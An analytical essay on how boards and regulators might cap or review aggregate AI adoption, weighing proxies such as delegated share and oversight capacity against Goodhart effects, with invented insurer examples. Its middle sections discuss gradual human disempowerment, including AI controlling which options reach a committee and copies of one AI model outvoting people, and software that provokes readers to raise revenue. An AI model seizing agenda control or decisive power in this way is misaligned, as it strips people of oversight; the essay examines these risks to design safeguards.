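# Choosing which quantity to cap or review as AI is adopted step by step

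## Why the total would be decided directly, and what such a decision contains

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually enters offices, firms and governments through many separate decisions. A hospital buys a program that writes up consultations, a bank lets another screen loan applications, and a ministry tries a third on its incoming post. There is generally a decent reason for each decision, but as a rule nobody decides the aggregate, the total or share that many such decisions add up to, such as the share of a country's loan applications that software now settles. One remedy is for a legislature, a regulator or a company board to decide it directly. It picks a quantity, has someone count it, and commits in advance to what will happen at a certain level. The effect of that commitment depends heavily on which quantity it picks.

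The case for deciding totals is older than AI. It comes from an economist who lost his train.

### The Ithaca railway

In the 1950s a passenger train served Ithaca, New York. *A Closed Road* (2016), a short retelling on the curiosities website Futility Closet, describes the train as slow and uncomfortable but the only reliable way into town, since it ran in all weather. On good days, people who could go by car, bus or air did so, and the railway could not sustain the service on bad-day traffic alone. It ended the service in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters who had been driving instead.

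The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described the problem in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", an essay published in the journal *Kyklos* in 1966. In his explanation, each traveller decides about one trip, while the railway decides once, for years ahead, whether to run trains at all, based on the total revenue from thousands of trips. The travellers' choices therefore settle whether the trains run, although none of them ever considers that question. Kahn wrote, in a passage quoted by Futility Closet, that if a hundred consumers each choose x and the market turns their choices into a large outcome X, it does not follow that the same people would have chosen X if asked about it directly.

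Nobody in this story makes a mistake. Let *b* be what a traveller gains by driving on a given day, *V* what the survival of the railway is worth to her over a year, and *p* the chance that her one unsold ticket closes the line. She should drive whenever *b* is greater than *pV*. With thousands of other travellers, *p* is practically zero, so she should drive for almost any gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that driving saves her $3 a trip on 20 trips a year, and that she would pay $100 a year to keep the trains. If everyone like her drives, the line closes, and each of them saves $60 and loses something worth $100. Foresight would not have helped her, because if she alone had kept taking the train, she would have given up the $60 and still lost the line.

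Residents could buy individual train trips, but nobody offered them, for sale or on a ballot, the choice between an Ithaca with a railway and somewhat fewer car journeys, and one with neither the railway nor the cost of running it. Kahn proposed testing whether people would have wanted the railway by having each resident ask herself what she would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep it. To the extent that her pledge exceeds what she actually spent on fares, the closure was a market failure.

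The test is a good one, but Kahn reported trying it only on himself. It should also require that the pledges together cover the cost of running the trains. Otherwise, people may have been sorry to lose the line and still right not to pay for it. The later literature is similarly short on evidence. William Odum, an ecologist who applied the idea to the environment, wrote that most of Ithaca's inhabitants would have preferred to keep the train, but he cited no survey. The structure of the argument is sound whatever the people of Ithaca wanted. It shows that a total can arise without anyone's consent, but not whether they would have refused it.

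A second mechanism, by which small choices change the terms of later ones, makes the first one worse. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a teaching summary of Kahn's essay, describes how the railways declined. As passengers left, the lines found it harder to attract capital and competent managers, the service got worse, and driving became the more sensible choice for the remaining passengers. Even if the roads fill up, people will keep preferring the car as long as the trains deteriorate faster than the traffic does. By then a comparison of car and train correctly favours the car, but earlier choices have ruined the train service being compared.

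### The same thing in an office

In an invented insurance office, twelve people handle claims for damage to houses. In the first year the manager brings in AI to draft letters, which saves time and pleases the staff. Later the AI also estimates repair costs from photographs, then sorts claims into simple and difficult, then proposes decisions on the simple ones, and finally issues those decisions itself. At each step the manager compares the AI with a person on that one task, and assumes that experienced assessors will be available if something goes wrong. But as people leave, the manager sees no need to replace them all. After three years the office has five claims handlers, and the two newest have never assessed a damaged roof without the AI's estimate in front of them.

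Like the railway, the assessors were slower than the alternative on an ordinary day but were the only option that worked on a bad one. Kahn's second mechanism is also present, because each loss of skill makes the next comparison between person and AI favor the AI more strongly. No one ever compared the office of twelve with the office of five and asked which the firm wanted.

The comparison with Ithaca breaks down in two places, one that makes the problem easier to manage and one that makes it harder. An office has a manager who could add up the steps on a single sheet of paper, which Ithaca's travellers did not have, although a few hundred insurers have no shared manager either and may have no equivalent of the railway company. Ithaca's loss was also announced and had a date, whereas an industry can lose the ability to assess a roof without anyone announcing it. The fear of gradual disempowerment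 is that this will happen nearly everywhere, and that people will lose influence over society through many small replacements by AI, without any sudden takeover.

### Putting the total to a decision

If the problem is that nobody was ever offered the large choice, the obvious remedy is to offer it. Living Economics imagines doing this for the car. 75 years ago, a visitor from outer space proposes a machine that will carry each of us around at 60 to 80 miles an hour, but will also bring 40,000 deaths a year, global warming, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and suburban sprawl. The summary argues that if there is some chance people would have refused, then reaching the same result one purchase at a time is a case of Kahn's tyranny of small decisions. "Some chance" is a low bar, and plenty of people would have accepted the car. That isn't a reason to withhold the choice, since a decision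 about the total may well approve it.

Unlike any real government, the visitor knows the full consequences in advance. In the first year, nobody in the insurance office could have described the third. The remedy therefore needs a quantity that people can count while the change is under way and they can still turn back, rather than a single yes or no to the finished result. Timing matters because such changes can become hard to reverse. Canals, roads, wells and retirement villages had dried out the Florida Everglades one project at a time, and Odum (1982) wrote in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* that it was not clear how anyone could reverse the "decision" to degrade them.

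He was also pessimistic about the remedy. Large decisions naturally belong at a high level of government, but he observed that agencies there get tangled in their own procedures and leave matters to the lower levels by default. Planners and politicians find it much easier to rule on one tract of land than to plan for a region. The same seems plausible for AI, since a department can approve a tool in an afternoon, while a policy on its total reliance on such tools would take months and offend more people.

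Kahn also offers a stronger caution, based on experience. In 1977 he became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that then controlled air fares and routes in the United States, and he spent his time there dismantling its controls. Kahn (1979), in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, explained that when fares were fixed, airlines competed on service instead, above all by scheduling more flights. Planes flew emptier, the cost per passenger rose, and the high costs then seemed to justify the high fares. A thorough regulator responds by controlling the schedules as well, then the advertising, the travel agents' commissions and the size of the sandwiches. Kahn compared this to plugging a dike in which industry keeps finding new holes, and wrote that "an ingenious regulator will never run out of fingers". Anyone who limits one number in AI adoption should expect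 activity to move to whatever the limit does not cover.

Kahn had learned a related lesson with natural gas. Joskow and Noll, two economists who knew him well, recount in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917-2010* that he devised a scheme for federal regulators with a low price for old, cheap gas and a high price for new, costly gas, so that producers would earn the true cost of each extra unit. But the two prices were averaged further down the supply chain, so buyers never faced the higher price of new gas, and gas price regulation as a whole brought serious shortages. By their account, Kahn came to believe that one has to weigh the costs of imperfect regulation against the costs of imperfect markets, and that policies meant to improve markets often made things worse.

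In his writing on monopoly law in the 1950s, he also argued that the law should set standards of conduct and leave businesses free within them, and he doubted that a large market share alone was a reliable sign of anything wrong. Applied to AI, this view would mean regulating how firms use it and ignoring how much they use. That seems right where there is a bad act to forbid. But it would not have helped in Ithaca, where no traveller did anything that a sensible rule would prohibit. The case for deciding a total applies only to harms of that sort, where every step is acceptable on its own.

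### The parts of the decision

Suppose the insurer's board adopts a rule that AI may settle no more than 40 percent of the house claims that the firm's three offices close in any quarter. The starting point is last year's share, 10 percent. The internal auditor works out the share from a random sample of closed files. If the share exceeds 40 percent, new claims go to human assessors until it comes down. This rule contains six separate choices, and changing any of them would make it a different rule.

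The unit is what the auditor counts. The board chose claims, but it could have chosen money or working hours. If a quarter brings 800 small claims of $500 and 200 large ones of $8,000, and AI settles all the small ones and none of the large, it has settled 80 percent of the claims but 20 percent of the money. The firm would then exceed a 40 percent limit on claims but not a 40 percent limit on money. The board must also say whether AI has "settled" a claim when a person clicks to confirm what it proposed.

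The rule must also set a boundary that specifies whose decisions count, and where. If it covers three offices and the firm sends its claims to a contractor, the share falls but nothing else changes. In the Everglades, the people approving a road and the people approving a well could each have kept their own total, but the water crossed all of their territories, so only a count covering the whole region would have been useful.

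The baseline is the point from which one measures change. By Odum's figures, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970, or about 3.4 percent a year if the rate was constant. An official who compared each year only with the one before would have reported twenty small declines and never the disastrous total loss since 1950.

The people best placed to do the measuring are often those whom the limit constrains. Regulators know less about a firm than the firm does, which Joskow and Noll count among the lessons of Kahn's years in office. An internal auditor can open every file but answers to the board, while an outside inspector is more independent but sees less.

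The level is the number itself, and a precise number can still be a poor choice. In 1968 the US Department of Justice had a policy of challenging any merger between two firms that each held more than 5 percent of a market. In 1966 the Supreme Court had ruled against a merger between two Los Angeles supermarket chains with a combined share of around 8 percent. About two decades later, one of the two chains, Von's, got permission to buy the local stores of the city's biggest chain.

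The last part of such a decision is the consequence. The marshland figure has a unit, a boundary and a baseline, but it only recorded what had already happened. It did not protect the marshes, because nobody had set a level or tied any action to one. A number becomes a decision about the total only when someone has settled beforehand what follows from it. This consequence commonly takes one of three forms.

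A cap is a level that an aggregate may not exceed, like the insurer's 40 percent. A floor is a level that an aggregate may not fall below. For example, the board might instead have required an average of at least 20 minutes of a person's time per claim. A review trigger is a level that, once crossed, requires a named body to decide whether adoption continues. With a trigger at 40 percent, the AI could go on settling claims, but the board would have to meet, review how the office had changed, and vote.

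The review trigger comes closest to answering Kahn's complaint that nobody ever asked the question. A cap goes further by answering it in advance, so whoever sets the cap needs to know more about where the harm begins. A trigger requires less knowledge but more resolve, because the named body can always meet, note the figure and change nothing. The decision would then be made by default, as Odum described, even though the meeting was recorded.

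All three forms need a quantity. For each of the five main candidates, one can ask whether anybody can measure it, how people might game it, and whether it rises and falls with the harm they fear.

- The delegated share is the fraction of decisions in a defined set that AI makes or effectively settles.
- Oversight capacity is how much understanding and checking of the AI's work the available people and tools could supply, which one compares with how much the work requires.
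- Provider concentration is how far the use of AI gathers in a few suppliers.
- Displacement is the paid human work that would have existed had nobody adopted AI.
- Limits on AI research apply inside the laboratories that build AI, and restrict how far or how fast AI takes over the work of developing its successors.

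## Naming the harm the number is meant to stand for

The insurer's board limits the share of claims that AI settles because it fears a harm it cannot count. The share, whether 40 percent or any other figure, is a measurable proxy for that harm. Whether it is a good proxy depends on what the harm is. A board can pass a cap without agreeing on what harm it is meant to prevent, and its members will discover that they disagree when the first hard case comes up.

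### Five reasons for the same cap

Imagine that five directors voted for the cap, each with a different fear in mind.

One director fears errors that nobody notices. A tired assessor misjudges one roof, but an AI that assesses slate incorrectly misjudges every slate roof in the country in the same direction, and the customers it underpays have nothing to compare their payment with. If it settles 20,000 claims a year and gets 2 percent wrong, it makes 400 bad decisions, and the damage depends on how many the checkers catch. This director could accept the AI settling 80 percent of claims if the checkers kept up, but should object to 10 percent if nobody checks.

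Another director fears the loss of skill, which may get worse as the AI gets better. In a theoretical model from MIT, people's efforts to learn also add to a stock of common knowledge, and AI that answers well gives them less reason to learn. Moderately accurate AI can still do more good than harm in this model, but with very accurate AI the loss of common knowledge outweighs the benefit. So an upgrade that makes the AI more accurate ought to worry this director, even though it reassures the one who fears errors.

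The director who fears dependence on one supplier is worried partly about failures happening at the same time. Suppose a hundred insurers use AI systems that each fail on 1 percent of days. On average, one insurer's AI is down on any given day, whether the insurers use a hundred unrelated systems or all rent the same one. But if they share a system, then on three or four days a year nobody in the country can get a claim settled by AI. The supplier can also raise its prices or change its terms, because no customer can leave quickly. The share of claims that AI settles could be the same whether or not the insurers share a system.

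A fourth director worries about the staff's income. The firm could let AI settle 90 percent of claims and keep everyone on full pay, or it could stay under 40 percent and still dismiss half the claims handlers, because AI now writes the letters and estimates the repairs for the claims that people settle. Money can make up for this harm more directly than for the other four.

The last director has trouble explaining her concern because she cannot point to anything that would go wrong in the building. She fears that if most firms and public offices do what this one is doing, people will no longer have much say over how their society changes.

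Now the manager asks to raise the share to 60 percent, and offers to hire four more checkers and sign up a second supplier. This proposal offers something to the directors who fear errors or dependence but nothing to the other three, although all five voted for the same rule.

### How people could lose their influence

Four of these fears are familiar from older technologies. The loss of collective influence needs more explanation, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. The paper asks what keeps economies, states and cultures serving human interests tolerably well. Part of the answer is that people exercise deliberate control by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also always needed large numbers of people to function, which has given them a reason to treat people reasonably. This dependence is easy to overlook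 because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

A firm that needs workers has to offer them something, and workers who dislike what it does can quit, strike or talk to a journalist. It also has to make things households want, because households have money to spend, much of it from wages. A government that depends on taxes from those wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to pay. It also needs clerks and soldiers to carry out its orders, and they may refuse. Votes have more influence when firms and governments depend on people in these ways.

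If AI can do most of the work more cheaply, employers have less to fear from people quitting. As wages shrink as a share of national income, households matter less as customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. They compare it to rentier states, which live off oil or other natural resources and depend less on taxing their people. The comparison is useful, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

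Competition then spreads the change, because organisations that keep people lose ground to those that replace them. AI may also pursue bad incentives more effectively than people did. If a news site earns more when its readers are angry, software built to raise revenue may provoke them even where an editor might have scruples about doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting to protect jobs may not be enough, because pressures in one part of society spill over into the others. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on influencing the law and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. This can happen without any AI rebelling or conspiring. They conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they call that outcome an existential catastrophe.

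People can lose their influence without becoming poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a population that stays numerous and prosperous and keeps its formal authority, but has no effective influence. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. Lost income is a separate harm, because a government could replace every lost wage with a monthly payment and the recipients would still have lost the power to withhold their work.

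Checking that people are still in their jobs doesn't help much either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, and the teams outperform everyone else, important work can drift away from human values even though a person's name is still on all of it.

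None of this has been measured. Nobody has observed a society that could do without its people, so the claim that the need for people matters so much is an inference from cases where that need was only partly missing.

### Whether loyal AI would prevent it

Many people who worry about AI think this story would no longer hold if engineers solved alignment, so that each AI reliably did what the person it worked for wanted. They argue that an owner with such an AI would lose nothing by handing it her decisions, just as she loses nothing by hiring a good manager. If she asked whether a proposed reorganisation would leave her powerless, it would tell her. Shareholders and ministers want to keep their power, so they would act on such advice without needing any broad agreement among themselves. One reply to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the related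 claim that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem that corrigibility would solve, where a corrigible AI is roughly one that lets people correct it or switch it off.

Most AI will work for organisations, pursuing a company's targets or following a ministry's rules. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those organisations have served people partly because they needed people's cooperation, and AI that is perfectly loyal to the organisation removes that need. Considering an AI's advice also takes time, so a board that spends two weeks on a recommendation may be competing with a firm whose AI decides in seconds.

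The strength of the objection depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a company back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose the company loses a tenth of its size, then grows as fast as its rivals. It stays at 90 percent of their size, which it can probably survive. If instead it grows by 8 percent a year while they grow by 10, they will be more than twice as large after 40 years. The objection is persuasive if the setback happens once but weak if growth is slower every year, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

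Even where the objection succeeds, the people who stay in charge are the ones who own or command the AI. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes three cases: power gathers in a few hands, every actor gets stuck in a situation that none of them wanted, or human influence in general fades. The first is enough to worry our fifth director, and a number that only shows whether some human is in control would miss it.

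### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have a different objection: they hold that AI should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they argue that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when organisations use AI, so people can intervene at many points. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists some of the things that slow the process down: firms have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation.

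They also warn against confusing access with use. In surveys by the American Medical Association, about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Most of the AI use they reported was more mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Those figures are a poor guide to doctors' use of AI at the end of 2026, but the distinction still matters when choosing a quantity, because a count of the offices that have bought an AI tool would be a very poor measure of what they let it decide.

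Slowness alone, however, doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because their account is already about slow change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Ithaca's railway took years to fail, so the pace of change matters less than whether people correct course along the way.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would at least try to resist. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the resistance and conflict that large technological changes usually provoke. His argument seems to me too quick to be reassuring, and he does not offer it as reassurance, since he expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could itself cause a major social rupture.

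Kulveit and colleagues would reply that resistance works through strikes, votes and purchases, which lose force as institutions stop needing people. Protest is therefore likely to achieve more if it comes early. A cap or review trigger arranges some of that resistance in advance, while people can still enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

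### Counting who can still decide

Influence is hard to score, but one can at least count who is able to decide. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. Their subject is collective human agency, which The Washington Stand paraphrases roughly as people's ability to make the choices that matter about their shared resources, institutions and society.

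The model is about decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members, when they agree, get their way whatever everyone else does. It is minimal if it has nobody to spare, so that losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three pathways by which people lose ground:

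- Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in deciding roles.
- AI enfranchisement gives AI deciding power of its own.
- Agenda control lets AI shape which options reach the people who decide.

Take a committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three of them can pass a motion, which makes ten minimal coalitions. Then one member retires, and the committee gives her vote to an AI. There are still ten minimal coalitions, and each still has three members, but only four of them now consist entirely of people. The other six contain the AI and two people. Passing a motion used to take three people, and now two are enough if the AI agrees. Here is what happens to the ten coalitions if more seats go the same way:

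| Seats held by AI | People only | People and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The number and size of the coalitions stay the same, so tracking only those would miss the change in who belongs to them. That composition changes most when an AI takes the first seat, because six of the ten all-human coalitions disappear. Once AIs hold a third seat, they can outvote everyone else.

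The size of the required majority can even mislead. If all five people stay and the AI gets a sixth vote, a majority takes four votes instead of three, so the committee appears to need broader agreement than before. But three people who could once decide by themselves now need either a fourth colleague or the AI, and ten of the fifteen possible four-vote majorities include the AI.

The table assumes that the AIs vote independently. If the three AI seats belong to copies of one AI model that always vote alike, those copies win every vote, and no other minimal coalition is left. This is the terminal state of the voting model, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator also fits that description, as does a committee in which all five people must agree to everything, so the number of coalitions means little unless we know who is in them. In RAND's *Will We Know If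 AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons why people might not recover from an end state in which AI is in control. The AIs would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

Even if people cast all five votes freely, an AI that chooses which two proposals the committee votes on can decide the result. Suppose the town has money for only one of a clinic, a school and a road. Two members prefer the clinic, then the school, then the road. Two others prefer the school, then the road, then the clinic. The fifth prefers the road, then the clinic, then the school. If the AI offers the clinic and the school, the clinic wins by three votes to two. If it offers the school and the road, the school wins by four to one. If it offers the road and the clinic, the road wins by three to two.

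Agenda control can also work without such a neat arrangement of preferences. For example, all five members might have liked a library best, but the AI left it off the list. Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle because people do not know about the options they never see.

If only votes count, this committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three people each, and the AI's share of its decisions is zero. The AI has a share only if getting a proposal onto the list counts as part of the decision, in which case every coalition that can pass something must include the AI. Anyone counting decisions therefore has to ask who drew up the options as well as who chose among them.

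The model suits boards, panels and parliaments, where written rules establish who can decide. Moon and Boudreaux think their metrics apply to a wide variety of decisions, and recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. It is harder to see how anyone would list the decisive coalitions in a labour market or a culture, where much of the influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues lies. Boudreaux also suggests simpler signs to watch, such as how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task it handles. These are easier to count, but a falling override rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking its work.

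### Which quantity might stand for which harm

The table pairs each harm with its most plausible proxy. Limits on AI research have no row because they affect how quickly AI becomes able to cause any of these harms. They relate most closely to the loss of collective influence, since they keep people involved in deciding what the next AI systems will be like. The oversight gap is the amount of checking the AI's work requires minus the amount people do.

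| Harm | Quantity that might stand for it | How the number could look fine while the harm grows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of collective human influence | Delegated share of important decisions, including who draws up the options | People cast every vote, but on a list that AI has narrowed |
| Unnoticed errors at scale | Oversight gap | Reviewers spend the required time and approve everything |
| Loss of skill | Oversight capacity, tested without the AI's help | Experienced staff keep the results up, and nobody trains their successors |
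| Common failure or leverage through one supplier | Provider concentration | Several suppliers resell the same underlying model |
| Lost income | Displacement | Firms keep their staff but cut hours or pay |

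## Testing a candidate for measurement, gaming and fit

Before writing a rule, a board can check for each of the three reasons a number can look fine while the harm grows.

The auditor may report the wrong figure, and the difference between that figure and the true quantity is the measurement gap. Suppose AI settled 44 percent of the insurer's claims last quarter, and the auditor draws a random sample of 200 files. About one time in seven, her sample will show 40 percent or less, and the firm will pass. A sample of 2,400 files would make that mistake very rare. But a larger sample won't help if she counts every claim that a person clicked on as settled by a person.

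The firm may also behave differently because of the rule. Before the cap, a claims handler's click usually meant that she had read the file, but the cap gives her manager a reason to collect clicks whether or not she reads the files. He can also send files to a contractor, or hold the share just below the limit, as firms often do with legal thresholds. The gaming gap is the difference between the quantity before and after people respond to the rule.

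A quantity that can be measured exactly and is hard to fake may still be a poor fit if it has little to do with the harm. An inspector could measure the insurer's floor area to the square metre, and the firm would find it hard to fake, but capping it would not prevent any wrong decisions. The number of unnoticed errors fits the harm perfectly, but nobody can count it directly. Most real candidates fall between these two, and those that are easier to measure often fit the harm less well.

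The body that makes the decision must also be able to change the quantity. The insurer's board can send claims back to human staff tomorrow. A town council could count how many of its residents use chatbots at work, but it cannot change that number.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

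Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. If an insurer ranks its branches by the errors found in a spot check, the best branch is probably good and probably also lucky. When luck varies as much as quality does, a branch that scores ten errors better than average is likely to be only about five better. A more exact measure reduces this effect, but only a perfect one would eliminate it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the law's consequences depend on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. If huge discrepancies are rare enough, pushing the measure ever harder eventually becomes useless, but if they are more common, it can do harm.

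Extremal Goodhart arises when people rely on a relationship outside the range where they observed it. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed is least accurate in a hurricane. An insurer may find that errors rise slowly as AI's share of the work goes from 10 to 40 percent, and still not know how errors behave at 90 percent, when it has few people left who have ever assessed a roof.

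In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A map of wind speeds is a good guide to where to build windmills until there are enough of them to slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The British in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Under a cap that counts claims, a manager could let AI settle the 40 percent worth the most money and leave small claims, such as broken windows, to his staff.

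Manheim and Garrabrant note that these effects matter more when people put more effort into improving the proxy. Firms put less effort into improving a figure that only appears in an annual report than one that can cost them money. Years of reliable data from before a rule are therefore weak evidence that the number will stay reliable under it.

A number can also lose its meaning without any cheating, because people focus on what is measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In the main version, her discomfort depends only on her total effort, so she puts each extra hour where it pays best. If the employer pays for the measured tasks but cannot pay for the others, she puts no effort into the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder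 it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any task that competes with it, and that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best contract. Opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores had made a similar argument, that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

A claims checker has to get through files and think about them. A bonus for each file checked would encourage the checker to rush the thinking. A minimum of 20 minutes per claim is better because it removes the gain from rushing, but it still measures only time spent.

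Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers who cannot measure the work they care about can restrict the activities that compete with it. This is how they explain why a bureaucrat on a fixed wage gets less freedom during office hours than a salesperson on commission. The insurer's board could similarly limit how many AI decisions each checker receives in a day and give her no other duties during that time. She would then gain nothing by hurrying, though her attention might still wander.

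### A proxy that worked until someone capped it

Three invented insurers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each close 1,000 claims a quarter. An error goes unnoticed in 1 percent of the claims that an assessor handles carefully and in 4 percent of those that AI settles. Ash has enough staff to assess 600 claims carefully, Birch 400 and Cedar 200, and each lets AI settle the rest.

A regulator who compares the firms finds a perfect correlation between AI share and unnoticed errors, with six more errors for every 20 points of share. She caps the share at 40 percent and expects all three firms to end up with 22 errors, like Ash.

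Birch and Cedar can comply by hiring careful assessors, or by having someone click to confirm the AI's decisions so that those claims count as human. They can also make existing staff rush through the extra claims, in which case 7 percent of those claims go wrong. The table shows the unnoticed errors that result from each approach.

| Insurer | AI share before the cap | Errors before | Errors after hiring | Errors after clicking | Errors after rushing |
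|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Birch | 60% | 28 | 22 | 28 | 34 |
| Cedar | 80% | 34 | 22 | 34 | 46 |
| Total | | 84 | 66 | 84 | 102 |

In the last three columns, every firm reports 40 percent, so the regulator sees the same success whether errors have fallen by a fifth, stayed the same or risen by a fifth. A stricter definition of "settled" would catch clicking, which is a form of gaming. Rushing is not gaming, because people really do settle those claims, and a better audit would only confirm the 40 percent. The AI share was a good guide to errors as long as the alternative to AI was a careful person, but the cap changed how people handled claims.

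### Whether the harm runs through the number

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths is slow, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. But a surrogate that correlates with the outcome can still be a poor guide to whether a treatment works. After a heart attack, frequent premature heartbeats go with a worse outlook, so doctors hoped that drugs which suppress the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers stopped early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo.

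Prentice's *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989) proposed a much stricter standard. If *S* is a patient's history on the surrogate and *x* is her treatment, the death rate given both *S* and *x* must equal the death rate given *S* alone, so that knowing the treatment adds nothing to a prediction of her risk. The surrogate must also be related to the risk, since otherwise an irrelevant measurement could qualify. A surrogate fails this standard if the treatment also affects the outcome through a pathway that bypasses it, as the heart drugs evidently did.

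The AI share fails this test in the example of the three insurers. Ash had a 40 percent share without any rule requiring it and made 22 errors. Birch was forced to cut its share to 40 percent, its staff rushed, and it made 34 errors. Their error counts differ at the same share, so the cap affects errors by some route other than the share.

Limiting a proxy can reduce only the harm that comes from what the proxy measures. If 60 percent of an insurer's unnoticed errors come from claims that AI settles, and the other 40 percent from repair estimates that people copy from the AI, then even a ban on AI settlement can remove at most 60 percent of the errors.

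Prentice also insisted that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the AI share is a fair proxy for errors under a rule that funds new assessors, but a bad one under a cap alone. Whether a quantity is a good proxy therefore depends on what the rule will make people do.

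The standard is hard to meet even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for designing trials, describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use, and lists later statistical methods. Doctors can eventually count deaths and discover that a surrogate failed, and an insurer can reopen old claims and find the errors. AI regulators have no such later count for the loss of collective influence, so they have to justify any proxy with an argument about how the harm comes about.

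### Campsites and a muddy creek

One way to improve the fit is to limit something closer to the harm. In the 1980s, regulations for American national forests called for estimates of how many visitors each wilderness could take. Stankey, Cole and colleagues (1985), in *The Limits of Acceptable Change (LAC) System for Wilderness Planning*, a report for the US Forest Service, argued that visitor numbers predicted damage poorly, since even light use can substantially harm plants and soil. They proposed that managers decide what condition of the land was acceptable and measure its condition instead. Managers might record the area of bare ground within any five-acre circle, or how many other parties camped within sight or sound. Each part of the wilderness would have its own standards, stricter in pristine valleys than around popular lakes. The Forest Service first wrote such standards into a plan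 in 1987, for the Bob Marshall Wilderness Complex in Montana.

Stankey and colleagues kept visitor limits as a tool. If hikers met twice as many parties a day as the standard allowed, managers might start by halving the number of visitors and then keep measuring. But the researchers warned against setting a maximum number of visitors while the land was still in good condition. The relationship between use and damage was so poorly understood that the figure would be nearly meaningless, and people might assume all was well as long as use stayed below it.

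The insurer's board could copy this by setting a standard for unnoticed errors and lowering the AI's share only if errors exceeded it. Experts would reassess a sample of closed claims to estimate the errors. This works when damage shows up soon and can be reversed, as when managers close a campsite until the grass returns. But lost skill takes years to rebuild, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about collective influence, people could be unable to repair the damage by the time it is visible. For those harms, a limit on use is crude but acts early.

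A better quantity to cap is useful only if the body choosing it has the authority to cap it. Accotink Creek in northern Virginia had too few of the small creatures that live on a healthy stream bed, mainly because stormwater washed sediment into it. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the flow of stormwater into the creek, as a surrogate for the sediment, to 681.8 cubic feet per acre per day. Virginia's transport department sued. Hall (2013) explains in *Court Rules EPA Cannot Set TMDL For Stormwater* that the Clean Water Act required the agency to set daily limits for pollutants, and both sides agreed that sediment was a pollutant and stormwater was not. Judge Liam O'Grady ruled in January 2013 that the agency had no power to set a daily limit for something that was not a pollutant, Courthouse News reported. The agency did not appeal.

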